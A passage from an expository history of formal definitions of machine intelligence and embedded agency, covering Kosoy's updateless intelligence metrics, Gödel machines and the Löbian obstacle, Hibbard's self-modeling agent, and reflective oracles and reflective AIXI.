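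If the predictor instead reads the installed program and fills the boxes after step t, the program causes the prediction, so the causal scores are also 900,000 and 101,000. The causal measure therefore gives the less profitable answer only when something has predicted the program before it exists. For example, a competitor who knows a company's engineers can often guess what kind of product they will build.

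Kosoy wanted a measure that credits the one-box program but not the friend of the unicorns. In April 2013 she tried to repair the evidential measure by adding to the world model a process that tends to produce intelligent programs. The existence of a good program is then evidence for that process and not for unicorns. The definition is circular, because the process selects programs by their scores and the scores depend on the process. Kosoy did not prove that it has a solution. The repaired measure's best programs still take both boxes if the predictor works by modelling the process. She defended this at the time, arguing that the process is supposed to maximise intelligence and not utility, but in 2014 she went back to her other idea, updateless decision theory.

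### A test based on limited computation

Wei Dai described what became updateless decision theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). It treats an agent as an algorithm that receives an input and returns an output. The universe is a larger program that runs this algorithm, perhaps in several places. A predictor that simulates the agent also runs the algorithm, or a computation that always gives the same result. Choosing an output therefore determines the result of all these computations at once. The agent works out what each output would lead to in each possible universe and picks the one that is best on average, without first discarding the universes that its input seems to rule out.

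Dai applies this to counterfactual mugging, a puzzle Vladimir Nesov introduced earlier that year, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. An agent has $100. A reliable predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for the $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Averaged over both outcomes, an agent that pays ends up with (0 + 10,100)/2, or $5,050, and one that refuses ends up with $100. Updateless decision theory recommends paying, even though paying looks like a pure loss once the coin has landed heads.

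To turn this into a measure, one must make sense of supposing that a universe produces program Q when its laws and initial conditions may already determine that it produces something else. In *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*, Kosoy does so by limiting computation. She considers two programs that estimate a universe's utility. Both receive a complete description of the universe, including its laws and all the random numbers that decide chance events, and both must finish within T steps. One also receives the agent's program Q. Each has the smallest average squared error possible within the time limit.

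The gain is how much the estimate rises when the estimator receives Q. If T is close to zero, Q makes no difference because the estimator has no time to use its input. If T is very large, Q again makes no difference because the estimator can determine from the description alone which program the universe will produce. In between, the estimator may have time to compute what follows from Q but not to find Q itself. Kosoy defines T* as the time limit at which the gain is largest.

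In Newcomb's problem, suppose it takes a million steps to compute which program the programmer will install, and a thousand to compute what a given program implies about the boxes. With T at 50,000, an estimator that assigns both programs equal probability gives an estimate of 500,500, the average of 900,000 and 101,000. Given the information that the program takes one box, its estimate rises to 900,000, a gain of 399,500. With T at 10 or at 10 million, the gain is zero.

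Kosoy then calls Q maximally intelligent if Q is the best program for the time limit T* and the sort of universe that gives rise to Q. The one-box program in the example passes, because replacing it with the two-box program would lower the estimate from 900,000 to 101,000. The estimator treats the replacement as a fact it had not yet deduced, with implications for the prediction, rather than as a miracle that leaves the boxes unchanged.

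A program either passes or fails this test. Kosoy does not think it sensible to compare the sizes of two programs' gains, because T* depends on Q and the gains therefore generally come from estimators with different time limits. She mentions one possible score for programs that fail the test, but is not sure it is the right one. She also leaves open whether any program passes, which makes it hard to say that the 2013 proposal defines a most intelligent agent.

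### A score for every program

In February 2014 Kosoy published *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT*, where she called her earlier use of updateless decision theory unsatisfactory. She replaced the time-limited estimators with a general method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Kosoy found that Benja Fallenstein had already proposed essentially the same method.

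The method starts by tossing a fair coin for each statement to decide whether it is true. It then discards every set of results from which a contradiction can be proved in at most D symbols, where D now stands for the depth of analysis. For example, suppose there are two statements, A and B, and an axiom that A implies B. Of the four possible results, the one with A true and B false contradicts the axiom. The other three remain equally likely, so A has a probability of 1/3 and B has a probability of 2/3. If there is also a long proof of A, both probabilities rise to 1 once D is large enough to include it.

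The value of a choice is the expected utility given that the agent makes it, calculated at the greatest depth of analysis at which the choice still has a positive probability. The analysis stops just before it can prove that the agent will do something else. A reader asked whether this gives sensible results in the five-and-ten problem, where an agent that can predict its own choice cannot evaluate the alternative. Kosoy replied that it does in simple examples, because "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $10" has a short proof, while a proof of what the agent actually takes is long.

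The answer depends on that difference in length. If a universe's description explicitly contains the agent's program, a short proof shows that any other program is absent. The analysis must then stop before tracing what the other program would have done. For such universes, the method assigns utilities near 1/2 to most alternatives, because the digits of an unknown number are as likely to be 0 as 1.

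Kosoy also made the confidence in the maker's model, now called N, a matter of degree. A hypothesis H that takes L(H) bits to write down and agrees with N for t(H) steps has the weight

QS(H) = 2^(−L(H)) · (1 − e^(−t(H)/t))

where t is the time for which the maker expects N to hold. If t is 100, a hypothesis that agrees with N for ever keeps its full weight, one that agrees for 100 steps keeps 63%, and one that fails after a single step keeps about 1%.

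A reader worried that a very short hypothesis, such as one in which the states of the universe are just the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, could survive this penalty. The concern is justified for small t. In the earlier example, the 5-bit hypothesis began with 32,768 times the weight of the 20-bit one. A penalty factor of 0.01 still leaves it ahead by about 326 to 1, and t has to exceed roughly 33,000 before the 20-bit hypothesis overtakes it. Kosoy agreed that t must be large enough and conjectured that it has a critical value, above which an agent can use what it knows to learn more and below which it can't trust its own mind enough to conclude anything.

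The score of a program Q₀ is

I(Q₀) = E_QS[ E_max( U | the universe that H describes contains Q₀ ) ]

For each hypothesis, the inner expectation calculates the utility supposing that the hypothesis yields Q₀, using the greatest possible depth. The outer expectation averages these values over all hypotheses, weighted by QS(H). The weights do not depend on Q₀, so a program does not score higher for being common in high-utility universes. Within each hypothesis, the supposition also affects whatever depends logically on Q₀, including the predictor's forecast, so the one-box program's score includes the full box. Unlike the 2013 test, this formula assigns a number to every program.

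Kosoy does not derive an explicit description of the best program comparable to AIXI's equations. She expects none to be available, because the universe has to carry out the agent's computations, which take time and have side effects. If N describes a world that includes the programmer, the score becomes the answer to the practical question of what to program into a robot. A simpler N gives a notion of intelligence that depends less on who made the agent.

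### Reading the goal from storage

The same post includes a version without a fixed utility function. Kosoy connects the agent's machine to a storage device whose contents N does not specify, and the formula stored there at the start defines the utility. The score then averages over possible goals as well as possible universes, and the program can learn its goal by reading the device.

This is her remedy for the degeneracy problem. To get a high score, a program must read its instructions and act on them, much as a device in the heart-and-shield world can do well on opposite goals when it receives its goal.

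This version also avoids some of the problems with rewards. The formula can refer to the state of the world instead of an input. Because only the device's initial contents count, the agent gains nothing by overwriting them later. The evaluator still chooses how much each goal matters, since the lengths of the formulas depend on the language they are written in.

The goals can also refer only to what N can describe. If the machine cannot be destroyed in N, an agent that discovers it can be destroyed has a utility function that does not cover that outcome. Kosoy calls this a weak form of the duality problem and recommends models in which the machine can break. Another reader complained that she had neglected bridge rules, the part of a hypothesis that locates the agent's inputs and outputs in the physical world. She answered that every hypothesis must produce a history in N's terms, so its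 length already includes the translation from, say, quantum mechanics to the classical behaviour of a computer.

### An ideal machine in an imperfect world

Kosoy replaced this version too, about two weeks later. The right value of t was hard to determine, and she thought that fixing a model in advance went against the spirit of updateless decision theory. The version also had a serious practical defect. If N describes a human brain down to its elementary particles, and the agent learns that it is a computer simulation accurate only down to molecules, then N was wrong from the start. The agent therefore loses all grounds for trusting its own reasoning, although it reasons as well as before.

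Her March 2014 version uses two universes. In the ideal universe, the machine always follows its rules and nothing can damage it. In the physical universe, which follows the unmodified universal prior, anything computable may happen. The utility depends only on what happens in the physical universe. The two universes don't interact, but supposing that the ideal machine contains a certain program has logical implications for its imperfect copies in the physical universe. A program scores well if its imperfect copies do a lot of good.

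This removes t, but the utility function now has to give a value to every computable universe, including those that contain nothing like what the maker cares about. Kosoy returned to this requirement in *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*. For an agent that wants gliders in the Game of Life, her solution in March was to fix a way of reading any universe as a grid of cells. The agent's utility applies to the cells that obey the rules of Life, and another rule, such as a value of zero, covers the rest. She had meant to solve the ontology problem in 2013 by putting the relevant things into the model, but now whoever writes the utility function has to solve it.

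The choice of reference machine also remained a problem. Kosoy gave the example of a reference machine whose universal prior assigns a high probability to a universe full of creatures called Snarks. The Snarks produce enormous utility when they see a robot whose code is all zeros, and eat any other robot. Under this prior, a program of all zeros is the most intelligent. AIXI can change its mind about the Snarks after enough observations, but an embedded program may be doomed by its code before it has observed anything.

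Her next proposal divides the machine into a child and an adult. The child receives observations, and its only output is a program for the adult, which it writes to a block of memory. At the end of childhood, the machine copies this program into the adult, which starts to run it. The measure scores the child's code only by the program it writes, so Snarks that react to the child's own code cannot affect the result. The child also has time to learn which universe it is in before anything depends on its choice. Kosoy thought it would be valuable to prove that scores now depend only weakly on the reference machine, but she did not prove it. The proposal also treats the child as a dualistic agent whose computation has no side effects, an assumption that this line of research was meant to avoid.

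### What remained open

Of the five problems, Kosoy made the least progress on verifiability. In 2013 she suggested replacing the universal prior with a distribution that permits efficient learning, but doubted that this would be conceptually right. When a reader of *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* asked about the computing power required, she replied that she was defining a function that evaluates agents, and that this function is uncomputable, like the Legg-Hutter measure. So if natural selection did measure intelligence with limited resources, it did so by some method other than these formulas. In 2015, Soares still treated the question of how to score an agent inside its world as open.

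Readers also had trouble following the definitions. One commenter on the February version had first mistaken the weights QS(H) for probabilities that change as the agent gathers data, and could not see how the final formula depended on Q₀. A commenter on the March version, whose own work Kosoy had used, put off reading it for days because it seemed difficult and used so many abbreviations. He asked her to rewrite it in more standard terms so that more people could take part. Her next version used no notation until the final formula. One of its readers asked to see the calculation for a fully specified device, such as a thermostat or a circuit that adds 32-bit numbers. Kosoy answered that a literal calculation would be very complicated, because it involves uncomputable probabilities and a theory of logical uncertainty that might not yet be correct. She said she would consider working through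 a simplified example with a computable set of universes.

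## When an agent must judge its own successors, 2014

Orseau, Ring and Kosoy all score a program from outside its world. An agent that can rewrite its own code has to do some of this scoring from inside, because before each rewrite it must judge whether the new version would do better. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine decides this by mathematical proof. In 2014 Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares showed that agents that decide this way have trouble proving anything useful about successors that work the same way.

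### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a computer that can rewrite any part of its software once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Its utility function is typically the total reward expected over the rest of its lifetime. Computation uses up part of that lifetime, so the utility function also accounts for the time spent computing.

The initial software has two parts, which run side by side. A problem solver interacts with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. A proof searcher looks for improvements to the software, including itself. It works from axioms that describe the hardware, the rewards and costs, whatever the designers know about the environment, the utility function, and the initial software. A program can print its own code, so the software can contain its own description without circularity.

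The searcher tries out small programs called proof techniques, which build proofs line by line. They can add a line only by copying an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording part of the machine's current state, so they cannot produce an invalid proof. A proof technique also writes a candidate program for rewriting the software. The search succeeds when it reaches what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

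utility of running the candidate at time t > utility of continuing with the present software at time t

The machine then waits until t and runs the candidate, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher. The proof only has to show which side is larger, without calculating either. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment it takes to install. A machine with a life of 100 years might also prove that it should spend ten of them building faster hardware.

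Schmidhuber's main theorem is that every rewrite the machine carries out is globally optimal. This holds because "continuing with the present software" includes all the rewrites the searcher might find later. Suppose a candidate is worth 70, while continuing is worth 75 because a better candidate will probably turn up. The target theorem is false for the first candidate, so a machine with true axioms cannot prove it and does not switch to that candidate.

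Optimality here is relative to the utility function, the axioms, the initial proof searcher and the available resources. The theorem also assumes that the axioms are consistent, and it does not imply that the machine will ever improve. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, and Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove. One can construct environments in which it never proves a target theorem. He replies that humans could not do much in such cases either. This reply seems hasty, because people often adopt improvements on good evidence without a proof.

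The proof search also has a performance guarantee, but a weak one. If some proof technique would find a proof in n steps, the search needs at most a constant multiple of n steps. The constant is one divided by the technique's initial probability. For a technique of 50 instructions, each chosen from two possibilities, it is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. The machine may later speed up its search, but it has to find the first proof at the slow rate.

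Schmidhuber notes that in some "uninteresting" environments the best plan is to repeat one rewarding action as fast as possible, and that the machine may then delete its proof searcher. This amounts to accepting the Simpleton Gambit after proving that doing so is beneficial.

People asked Schmidhuber what would stop later rewrites from being destructive. He answered that the machine makes the first rewrite only if it can prove that the rewrite is useful given all the later rewrites it leads to. The machine therefore has to prove things about a future machine that also acts on proofs.

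### The Löbian obstacle

Fallenstein and Soares examined this requirement using Orseau and Ring's 2012 framework. AIXI's equations assume that later versions of the agent will maximise expected utility. In the 2012 framework, later versions are part of the environment, so the agent has to predict their behaviour. Fallenstein and Soares argue that if the 2012 equation represents the goal of programmers choosing an initial program, it also represents the goal of a self-improving agent choosing its next version.

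They simplify the framework to a single choice. The agent makes one observation and takes one action, which determines both what it does in the world and what program it runs afterwards. Leaving the code unchanged is therefore also a choice of successor.

The agent has a fallback action, such as doing nothing, and a suggester, a clever but not fully trusted component. The suggester proposes an action along with a proof that the action has at least as much expected utility as the fallback. The proof is written in some formal theory T, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. A verifier checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise, it takes the fallback.

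An outsider who believes what T proves can easily see that this agent does at least as well as its fallback, because the agent either takes the fallback or takes an action that T proves is at least as good.

Now suppose the suggester proposes an action that installs a new agent of the same design, with a new suggester and a new fallback. Suppose also that T proves the new fallback to be at least as good as the old one. The proof still needs one more step, which is that the new agent will do at least as well as its own fallback. The outsider's argument would supply this step, but only if T itself proves

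if T proves φ, then φ is true

where φ says that a given action is at least as good as the new fallback. Anyone who relies on T assumes this. But by Löb's theorem, if T proves this conditional for some statement φ, then T already proves φ.

The theorem follows from Gödel's result that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves the conditional, and add to T the axiom that φ is false. The extended theory then proves that T does not prove φ. But T fails to prove φ exactly when adding "φ is false" to T produces no contradiction. The extended theory therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's result it is inconsistent. So "φ is false" contradicts T, and T proves φ.

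If T proves the conditional for every statement, it therefore proves every statement, including 0 = 1. If T proves it only for the statements the agent needs, T still proves the absurd result that every action is at least as good as the new fallback, which would make the fallback the worst possible policy.

An ordinary theory such as ZFC lacks the conditional, so the proof fails. The agent cannot approve a successor that uses the same theory, even when the change is obviously safe. This is the Löbian obstacle, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013.

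Fallenstein and Soares point out that the Gödel machine also faces this problem. A Gödel machine is roughly an agent that stays as it is unless it can prove that a rewrite is better. But it can't prove that its own theory is consistent, and if the theory were inconsistent, the unchanged machine might later accept a faulty proof that happened to recommend the best possible policy. Because it can't rule this out, it can't prove that the rewrite is better. Schmidhuber also allows a weaker target theorem, which requires only that the rewrite be no worse, but the difficulty remains because the rewrite would still have to match the best possible policy.

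The machine can still prove some target theorems. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, it begins with a long setup phase that brings no reward, although it could get the maximum reward by pressing a lever from the start. Even the best later rewrite could not recover the reward from the missed presses, so the machine can prove that it should switch without settling whether its theory is consistent. The obstacle affects rewrites whose value depends on the proofs that later versions will accept, and a machine that is supposed to keep improving itself needs many such rewrites.

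The difficulty extends beyond agents that search for formal proofs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when they allow sentences that refer to themselves. These logics underlie most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy. The paper proposes two replacements that avoid the inconsistency.

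### The procrastination paradox

An agent that simply trusts its successors can also fail for a reason that involves no advanced logic. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent that wants a certain button pressed and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it will face the same choice at the next step, running the same code.

The agent reasons that if it leaves the button alone now, its next version will either press it or have found an argument that the button will get pressed anyway. The button gets pressed in both cases, so the agent sees no need to press it now. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so no version of the agent ever presses the button.

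In the formal version, the fallback is pressing the button, which is worth 1. If T includes the assumption that whatever T proves is true, then T proves that waiting is worth at least as much as pressing, and the agent waits. If T is ZFC, this proof fails and the agent presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. A good solution to the obstacle must let the agent approve safe rewrites but not endless delay.

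The informal argument requires only that the agent trust its successor's reasoning, so replacing proofs with something else may not help. Paul Christiano and colleagues designed a system that uses probabilities instead, partly to get around the Löbian obstacle, but Fallenstein found that almost the same paradox arises in it.

The button example depends on an agent that is indifferent to delay, and the horizon weights in the 2012 measure can remove that indifference. Suppose the agent gets a utility of 1 at every step from the moment it presses the button, and the steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Pressing now is worth 1, and pressing one step later is worth 1/2. If the agent knows only that its successor will do at least as well as pressing at the next step, waiting guarantees only 1/2, so the agent should press now. But the weights don't fix the logical problem, because a theory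 that proves its own soundness is still inconsistent and so also proves that waiting is better.

### Partial solutions

The simplest way around the obstacle is to let each version of the agent use a weaker theory than the one before. Let T₀ be ZFC, let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the agent is left with T₀ and cannot justify another rewrite in the same way. Fallenstein and Soares find this unsatisfactory. In their model, even keeping the same code counts as a rewrite, so an agent could use up its theories without changing anything else.

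They consider another of Fallenstein's results more promising. It gives an infinite sequence of true theories, each of which proves that the next is right about a certain class of statements. The numbering now goes up, so an agent can justify any number of rewrites. The class contains statements of the form "for every number n, ψ(n)", where a computer can check each ψ(n). If the environment is computable, "for every n, the AI does not destroy the world in the first n steps" has this form.

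Neither "The button is pressed at some step" nor the usual comparison of expected utilities has this form, so Fallenstein and Soares rewrite the comparison using discounted utilities. They add up an action's utility over its first n steps and assume the maximum for all later steps. If the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the steps after the third can add at most 1/8. The action is at least as good as the fallback if this optimistic total is never below the fallback's utility over any finite number of steps. When the utilities and weights are computable fractions, a computer can check each of these comparisons. However, the agent can have only goals that fit this pattern.

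Without the restriction, the theories cannot be true. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about infinite sequences of theories that extend ordinary arithmetic. If each theory proves, without restriction, that the next is sound, then all of them have only nonstandard models, which contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary number (0, 1, 2 and so on). The theories must therefore be wrong about the ordinary numbers. In the button example, such a theory might prove that somebody presses the button, but at a step that no amount of waiting would reach.

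*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) mentions a simpler way to avoid the problem, which is to forbid the successor to act and use it only to find proofs. The original agent can then check each proof itself and never has to trust the successor's judgement in general. But it also has to approve every action, so the successor can help with its research but can't act as an improved version of it. For successors that do act, the paper proposes a nonstandard logic based on what an agent can assert.

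Another approach replaces proofs with expected utility. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, start from Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They consider an updateless agent that chooses its entire policy in advance, and prove that it never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this unsatisfying because an agent that has settled everything in one calculation has no later decisions to trust, while a realistic agent has to trust a successor whose actions it cannot predict. For a version that makes its choices one at a time, they must also assume that these choices fit together well, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable".

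Both theorems also assume that two policies with the same outward behaviour have the same utility. This assumption fails in environments that punish an agent for its code, and in the Heating Up game, where the amount of computation affects the result. The theorems therefore leave out much of what distinguishes embedded agents from dualistic ones.

### The case for scoring from outside

Orseau and Ring say their framework "circumvents" the problem of self-reference, because it scores programs from outside. This works well in the button example. With the weights used above, a program that presses the button immediately scores 1, and a program that trusts its successors and waits forever scores 0. Computing these scores doesn't require knowing which theory the waiting program uses or whether its trust is justified. The Löbian obstacle limits what certain programs can prove, so it can lower their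 scores, but the scores remain well-defined.

This is a convincing defence of the definition. Fallenstein and Soares are concerned with how an agent would use the 2012 equation, and do not claim that the equation is inconsistent. An agent choosing its next version has no access to the scores, which are uncomputable if ρ is a universal mixture. It has to estimate them or prove something about them, using the same reasoning that its successor will use.

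Human programmers are in a slightly better position because they can believe that T is sound without having to derive this in T, which is how the outsider in Fallenstein and Soares's argument justifies the first agent. But the programmers are inside the world too, and they would like the machine to be able to repeat their argument after they have left. The best program under the 2012 measure may well have some way to do this, or may not need to, but knowing that the program exists does not help anyone write it.

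An agent that aims to maximize total reward over its lifetime cannot score candidates as an outside evaluator would, by running each one. Schmidhuber explains that testing a single program would take the agent's whole life, leaving no time to use the result. He turned to proofs because they can replace such tests.

### Evidence instead of proof

Builders of self-improving software have since gone back to testing, with shorter tests. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes coding agents that modify their own code. The system starts with one agent and archives the descendants that compile and can still edit code. It scores them on programming tasks, on the reasoning that improving one's own code is itself a programming task. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that accepts a change only if it passes a statistical test, and that limits the total probability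 of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement. For example, a 5% limit could allow 2.5% for the first test, 1.25% for the second, and so on. The limit holds only if the tests are valid, and it doesn't ensure that the system will find any improvements.

These methods avoid the Löbian obstacle because they don't try to prove that a successor's reasoning is sound. But a short test measures only a stand-in for the real goal. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that the gap between the two can lower a system's true score, even if the system never modifies its goals.

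In *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* (2014), Bill Hibbard suggested that an agent could learn from experience what its own improvements are worth. He considers an agent with limited computing resources, which can only approximate the best action. More resources would make its approximations more accurate, so it has a reason to acquire them. But it cannot find out how much they are worth by simulating its improved self, because that would take resources it doesn't have yet. Running the simulation slowly wouldn't work either, because the environment would keep changing in the meantime.

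AIXI-like agents calculate the value of an action by looking ahead through all possible futures, on the assumption that they will keep choosing in the same way. Hibbard's self-modeling agent looks back instead. For each past action, it calculates the discounted sum of the utilities that actually followed:

value of the action at step i = (uᵢ + γ·uᵢ₊₁ + γ²·uᵢ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹·uₜ) / (1 − γⁿ)

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, t is the present step, and n is the number of steps from i to t, inclusive. The division scales the sum up to what it would be if utilities of the same quality continued forever. For example, if γ is 1/2 and the utilities since the action were 1, 0 and 1, the sum is 1.25. Dividing by 7/8 gives about 1.43, out of a possible 2.

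The agent adds these values to its history as if they were observations. It then looks for the program that best explains the extended history, favouring shorter programs, and uses it to predict the value of each possible next action. The program has to model the agent and the environment together, because the values depend on both. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted value. It does not look further ahead, so it makes no assumption about what its future versions will be like or which theory they will use.

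Fallenstein gave a simple example of how this might work, which Hibbard (2015) quotes in an email to her. Suppose that whenever an agent upgrades its hardware, its average score goes up significantly. A model far too small to simulate the world can still capture this pattern and predict that another upgrade will help. Hibbard's own example comes from chess, where researchers have found an approximate relation between how many moves ahead a program searches and how well it plays. They can use it to predict the strength of an improved program before building it.

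In the email, Hibbard also claims that the agent can learn when to choose its actions at random, so that other agents can't predict them. He says it can learn how its utility function and world model change over time, too, which he thinks would prevent conflicts between its present values and the values it will learn later. He supports these claims by describing how the agent works, but his 2014 paper proves no theorem about its performance.

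The method is weakest for changes unlike any the agent has made before, which is where the Gödel machine would be most useful. Ten successful memory upgrades are good evidence about the eleventh but poor evidence about a new architecture. The agent also can't learn from its own fatal mistakes. Even if one rewrite in a thousand would destroy it, its history contains only rewrites it survived and may not reveal the danger. Hibbard's agent is also impractical as defined, since he says the computation needed to find the best model grows exponentially with the length of the history.

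Hibbard also answers the Löbian obstacle directly. According to current physics, the universe can hold at most about 10¹²⁰ bits of information. An agent in it has only finitely many possible environments, histories and programs to think about, so in principle it can settle any question about them by checking every case. It can do this with a finite theory, to which Löb's and Gödel's theorems don't apply, instead of a theory of all the whole numbers. But the agent could never carry out the check, because that many bits allow 2 to the power of 10¹²⁰ possible states and it has only part of the universe to compute with. To reason about its successors in a reasonable time, it needs short general arguments, including arguments about which proofs to trust. Hibbard accepts part of this, since he considers limited memory and speed, along with inaccurate models, a more serious problem for real agents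 than the paradoxes of logic.

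## Reinforcement learning rebuilt for embedded agents, 2015 to 2025

AIXI has no accurate hypothesis about a world that contains another AIXI. Between 2015 and 2025, several groups tried to remove this limitation while keeping most of the tools of reinforcement learning, such as action-observation histories and a preference for short programs. The groups put different parts of the agent into the world. Three of the four proposals below describe an ideal agent, and only the last gives a number for how well a particular agent performs.

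### Why AIXI is missing from its own hypotheses

AIXI's hypotheses are all the environments that a computer could simulate. To use them, AIXI has to determine what each program will output next, but some programs run forever without producing another output, and no ordinary program can always identify them. AIXI would need a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether a given program ever finishes. Simulating a world that contains AIXI would also require this oracle, so no ordinary program can do it, and that world is not among AIXI's hypotheses.

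Giving the hypotheses their own halting oracle does not help, as Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor explained in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (2015). A halting oracle can decide halting only for machines that don't have one. AIXI would need a stronger oracle to evaluate the new hypotheses, which would again make it more powerful than every world it could consider. Soares's predictor with limited time has the same problem.

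They also considered an oracle that reports a program's output and may answer either way if the program never finishes. This fails because a program can ask the oracle what the program itself will output and then return the opposite, so any answer the oracle gives is wrong.

### An oracle that may answer at random

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids the contradiction by using probabilities. Its machines can toss coins and consult an oracle, which answers questions about machines that consult it. Each question is whether a given machine M returns 1 with a probability greater than a given number p. The oracle must answer 1 if the probability is greater than p and 0 if it is smaller. If the two are equal, it may answer at random, with any odds.

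Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether it will return 1 with probability above 1/2, then does the opposite of what the oracle answers. If the oracle answers 1 with probability q, the machine returns 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were above 1/2, the oracle would always answer 1, making 1 − q equal to 0, a contradiction. If 1 − q were below 1/2, the oracle would always answer 0, making 1 − q equal to 1, also a contradiction. The only consistent value of 1 − q is therefore 1/2, where the oracle may answer at random.

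Some machines may still never finish. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) uses a version of the oracle that handles them by dividing the probability of running forever between the outputs 0 and 1. Suppose a machine returns 1 with probability 0.3, returns 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever. The oracle then answers every question about the machine as if it returned 1 with some fixed probability between 0.3 and 0.5.

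A program can use these answers to imitate any machine M without running it. It tosses a coin and, on heads, returns the oracle's answer for p = 1/2. On tails, it asks about p = 3/4 if that answer was 1 or p = 1/4 if it was 0, then tosses again, halving the remaining interval each time. If M returns 1 with probability 0.7, the answers for 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.6875 are 1, 0, 1 and 1. The program returns these answers with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, so they contribute 0.6875 to its chance of returning 1, and later answers contribute the rest of the 0.7. The program finishes after two tosses on average, even if M might run forever.

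### Agents in a shared world

Fallenstein and colleagues use the oracle to build a rational agent. The world is a program that runs the agent's decision procedure as one of its parts, and it may run other agents as well. In their example, the agent gets $20 for action 0 and $15 for action 1. If utility is the number of dollars divided by 20, the actions are worth 1 and 0.75. The agent describes a machine that returns 1 with probability

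(utility of action 1 − utility of action 0 + 1) / 2

and asks the oracle whether this is more than 1/2. Here it is 0.375, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes the $20. The decision requires only one question. Two agents can therefore reason about each other without each simulating the other forever.

If two such agents play matching pennies, the oracle's answers must make each of them choose heads half the time. If one player favored a side, the other would always choose the best response to that side, and the first would then do better by switching. Choosing heads or tails with equal probability is this game's Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that these agents always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle produces it.

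The second result would complicate basing a measure of intelligence on the oracle. If a hundred such agents share the roads with a program that always keeps left, all hundred keep left under one oracle and right under another, since each does best by matching the rest. The program drives safely in the first case and crashes in the second. A score would therefore depend on the choice of oracle as well as the reference machine.

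Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor define a predictor that has access to the same oracle as its hypotheses, so it can reason about worlds that depend on its own predictions. They prove that its predictions become accurate in every environment that a machine with the oracle can compute. One such environment outputs whichever bit the predictor considers less likely, and the predictor ends up giving each bit a probability of 1/2 there. They define a reflective AIXI in the same way. Its hypotheses include worlds with other reflective AIXIs, and once it learns that it is in one of these worlds, it roughly plays a Nash equilibrium.

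Researchers have since applied the construction more widely. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) models the players of a game as machines that share one reflective oracle, so they can reason about each other's strategies without an infinite regress. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) uses the construction for an agent that predicts its future reward without a model of the environment.

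### What a limit-computable oracle buys

No program can implement a reflective oracle exactly, but Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Fallenstein showed in 2016 that a limit-computable one exists. This means that a program can produce a sequence of estimates that approaches each of the oracle's answer probabilities, though it cannot in general compute how close each estimate is. Wyeth and Hutter point out that this gives reflective AIXI an anytime algorithm, which improves in the long run and which a user can stop at any moment for a provisional answer.

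Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI itself is not limit-computable. They also found a limit-computable version whose expected reward is within a chosen ε of the optimum, so the advantage of reflective AIXI is smaller than it first appears. Limit-computability sets no bound on the time needed to reach a good answer.

Reflective AIXI is embedded in the sense that its world can contain equally powerful agents that can reason about it. Its computation is still idealised, because the oracle answers immediately, uses no resources and can't break. Thinking therefore can't overheat the agent, as it can overheat a machine in Soares's Heating Up game. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor acknowledge that the real world contains no reflective oracles, and that real systems will have to predict each other while uncertain about mathematical facts. Wyeth and Hutter consider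 reflective AIXI an excellent approach to embeddedness, but they see its unlimited computation as a serious limitation because it leaves unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself.

Someone also has to tell the agent what would follow from each action. In the $20 example, the modeller does this by supplying a version of the world program that takes any action as input in place of the agent's actual output. Demski and Garrabrant called this gap an "agent-shaped hole" and said that making it was most of the work.

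### One distribution for actions and observations

Wyeth and Hutter also studied a simpler way to embed AIXI, which researchers had usually assumed, without proof, would fail. AIXI's hypotheses predict the agent's percepts (the observation and reward that arrive together at each step) given its actions, but not the actions themselves. The hypotheses of their agent, joint AIXI, predict the whole sequence of actions and percepts, so the same rules have to account for both.

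Joint AIXI uses a universal distribution over such sequences, again giving simpler hypotheses more weight. If h is the history and the agent takes action a, the probability of the next percept e is

ξ(e | h a) = Σ w(ν | h a) · ν(e | h a)

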